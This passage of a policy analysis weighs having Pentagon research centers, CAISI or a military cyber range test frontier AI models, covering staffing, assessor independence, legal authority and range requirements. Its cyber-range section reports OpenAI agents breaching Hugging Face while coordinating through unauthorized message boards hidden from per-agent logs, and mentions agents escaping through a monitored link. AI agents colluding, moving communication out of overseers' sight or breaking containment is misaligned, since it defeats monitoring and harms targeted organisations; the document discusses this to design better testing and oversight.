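At the top of the range, each of the 30 evaluations would get one staff year, or 12 people working for a month. That is a respectable team, but companies don't space their releases evenly. If five companies each submitted a model in the same month, each model would get six people.

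The total is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff years that Congress allows the Pentagon's centers. That share understates the burden, because most of the centers' staff are not experts in language models or hacking. If all the work went to the Software Engineering Institute, it would occupy 5 to 8 percent of the institute's roughly 700 staff, probably including many of the people most in demand for military projects.

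Military demand for those people is also growing. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president's June 2026 memorandum on getting new models to national security staff called for closer work with AI companies. Secure rooms may be scarce too. In June, GAO asked whether the Pentagon's own operational test office needed more secure workspace. Liu argues that the extra cost is manageable because the centers already have secure facilities, but the plan still sets aside at least 12 staff years for building test systems.

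### Whom the assessors work for

The best argument for the centers is that AI companies do not pay them. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes developers engaging outside assessors when, and in as much depth as, the developers think most useful. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. FedRAMP has a similar weakness, since cloud companies generally hire their own assessors. A center with a government task order would have less reason to please the developer, but the university or nonprofit that runs it should still have to disclose any money from AI companies.

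However, the centers depend on the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center, so assigning the tests to that center would do little to separate the tester from the judge. The under secretary for research and engineering sponsors the other three. That official publicly criticized Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon and also oversees the CDAO, which has orders to get new models to users within 30 days of release. If Lincoln Laboratory found that an Anthropic model was dangerous, or that a competitor's was safe, people would reasonably wonder whether the sponsor had influenced the result.

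Sponsoring agreements last no more than five years at a time, so a center that annoys its sponsor could lose its sponsorship. The risk is probably small in ordinary years, since sponsors seldom want to replace a laboratory they have relied on for decades. One Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. But even a center that expects to keep its contract may worry about losing particular projects. The Pentagon could offer some protection by letting the centers' reports go to Congress unedited, as the operational test director's reports do.

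The centers may also not test well. Gallo cites a 2022 GAO finding that the under secretary's office did not receive yearly information on its centers' performance. Liu replies that GAO's criticisms of such centers mostly concern management and cost, not technical skill. Liu may be right, but an agency could check using a method from GARD. It could give each center a model with a hacking ability that another team had already measured and see whether the center found it.

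The FedRAMP comparison is also weak because FedRAMP publishes its requirements, so a cloud company can prepare for an assessment and challenge a mistake. In June 2026 the program finalized rules for a faster process (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). By November the AI company Perplexity had become the first to earn full certification under those rules, at roughly the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). An AI developer could not prepare in the same way for a classified benchmark. Liu hopes outside assessors would encourage companies to take part by showing that the government treats them consistently. For that to work, a company would need to see at least its own verdicts, the number of attempts its model received and a summary of the method.

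Liu's second recommendation would make more of the system public by having NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. A partner would have to protect critical infrastructure, keep the model secure and log its use, and any commercial advantage it gained should be in proportion to the public benefit. Liu estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million. The criteria seem worthwhile whoever does the testing. When CISA started a cyber defense partnership in 2021 without clear membership rules, most of the first members were large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later asked for more transparency about how to join.

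### How CAISI could hire a Pentagon center

Liu's plan needs little new legal work because the Pentagon would be using its own centers. CAISI would have more to do if, for example, it wanted Lincoln Laboratory to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-3 Using an FFRDC* (2026), the laboratory's sponsor must permit the work and make sure it fits the laboratory's mission or special competency.

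CAISI also needs legal authority to buy the service. The usual fallback is the Economy Act, which covers purchases from other agencies when no more specific law applies. An official must determine in writing that the purchase is in the government's best interest and that a direct contract would be less convenient or more expensive, according to SamSearch's *FAR 17.502-2—The Economy Act* (2026). CAISI then sends the paperwork to the sponsor. If the sponsor agrees, CAISI can contract directly with the center, but it becomes responsible for following competition rules.

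The hardest part may be showing that no private company offers the work, since several already test models for developers. CAISI would have a good case if the test used classified attack methods, but a much weaker one for a test of medical advice, which any competent private laboratory could run.

Borrowing federal employees avoids some of these steps. The purchasing rules for interagency acquisitions do not cover reimbursable work by federal employees, apart from help with contracting, according to a notice in the Federal Register. CAISI could therefore pay for a few weeks of an NSA hacker's time more easily than it could hire a research center, if the NSA agreed to spare the person.

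CAISI can't compel help through any of these routes. The sponsor can refuse permission, and an agency can decline to lend its staff. Gallo describes the cap on staff years as a limit on work for the Defense Department, so work that CAISI paid for might not count against it. That would remove one reason to refuse, but the center's experts would still have less time for defense work.

### What a cyber range would add

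The Test Resource Management Center, part of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, plans for the department's major test ranges and checks whether the military services budget enough for them. It also manages the National Cyber Range Complex, which began as a DARPA project. The complex builds isolated copies of real networks, with simulated users and traffic. Testers attack a network, record what happens, and wipe the equipment so nothing dangerous remains for the next user.

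An AI agent needs some things that a human hacker does not:

| Need | What the range is built to provide | What CAISI would have to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A network with no route to the internet | A safe way for the agent to reach the model that controls it |
| Realistic targets | Copies of military and other networks | Copies of commercial email, banking and web services |
| Logging | Records of network traffic and changes to computers | Records of the model's prompts, answers and use of tools |
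| Accelerator chips | General computing equipment | Enough specialized chips to run a frontier model |
| Protection of model weights | Guarded rooms and classified networks | Rules on who can copy the weights and when to destroy them |

The range's specialty covers most of the first three needs. Isolation matters more for an agent than for a hired hacker, who knows not to attack a real company. The logs also have to include messages between agents. When OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July, hundreds of them coordinated through unauthorized message boards, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Someone reading each agent's log separately might have seen nothing alarming until they read the messages together.

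Suitable test targets may take time to build. A 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists urged the Pentagon to develop simulation environments for its own AI benchmarks, including some that imitate contested conditions. CAISI could share the cost of environments that both agencies need, such as a simulation of a power company's control network.

Accelerator chips, which carry out a model's calculations, could be the largest new expense. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. That would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would take more memory. If the range doesn't have enough spare chips, CAISI would have to buy them or find a company willing to install some there.

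Repeated attempts also require many copies of the network. If testers give the model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt takes two hours, the testing would take 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks on one network running day and night. Ten copies would cut that to just over eight days. Testers have to reset each copy after every attempt, because a password the model left behind in one attempt could make the next one easier.

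The model could stay on the company's servers and connect to the range through a closely monitored link. This would avoid moving the weights, but an agent might escape through the link, and the company's servers would receive every task. For classified tests, the company would have to bring a copy of the weights to the range, and the testers would probably have to destroy that copy afterward, since equipment seldom leaves a classified network intact. Each new version of the model would require another delivery.

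CAISI can use ordinary cloud servers to simulate a network as small as the one in the Kimi K3 test. A military range would be most useful for larger networks, industrial equipment and exercises against human defenders. CAISI would have to compete with military programs for range time, and those programs would presumably get priority because the ranges were built for them. GAO reported that Hegseth ordered the department in November 2025 to modernize its test infrastructure. This might eventually add capacity, but it could also keep the ranges busy while the work is under way.

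### Building the capacity at Commerce

Liu considers CAISI a poor choice for these tests because its budget is small and it might not finish them within 30 days. But the Pentagon centers would also need new money, and Congress could give CAISI the same $20 million to $50 million a year. The testers would then work for an agency that does not use the models in war. Liu also objects that the order keeps authority with national security agencies, but this applies more to the final decision than to the testing, since CAISI's staff can get security clearances too.

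Two papers offer some support for a larger CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes one that would run its own platforms for testing dangerous abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would make CAISI's tests mandatory but let a company release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The paper warns that this rule would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. It also argues that, with only about five leading developers, a government-run tester could be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

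Hiring would be CAISI's main difficulty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' national laboratory memo, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the limit for most government workers, and they pay senior researchers at least five times the limit. The memo proposes that Commerce sponsor its own research center, which could pay more. A small center would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as Liu's plan. The congressional ban on new centers applies only to the Defense Department.

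A new center would take roughly 12 to 18 months to set up after the first public notice. A company that releases a model every two months would release six to nine in that time. NIST might be able to start sooner with the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, an existing center that it sponsors and MITRE runs. CAISI is part of NIST, so it would not need the Pentagon's permission to use the center. The center works on cybersecurity rather than general model evaluation, but testing a model's hacking ability could fit its mission.

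The Pentagon's centers would probably still be the quickest source of staff for classified tests. Liu suggests a one-year pilot if full funding is unavailable, and CAISI could use that year to prepare its own team. The pilot's contract should require the center to give CAISI its unclassified test code and train CAISI's staff, so the work could continue if the Pentagon wanted its experts back.
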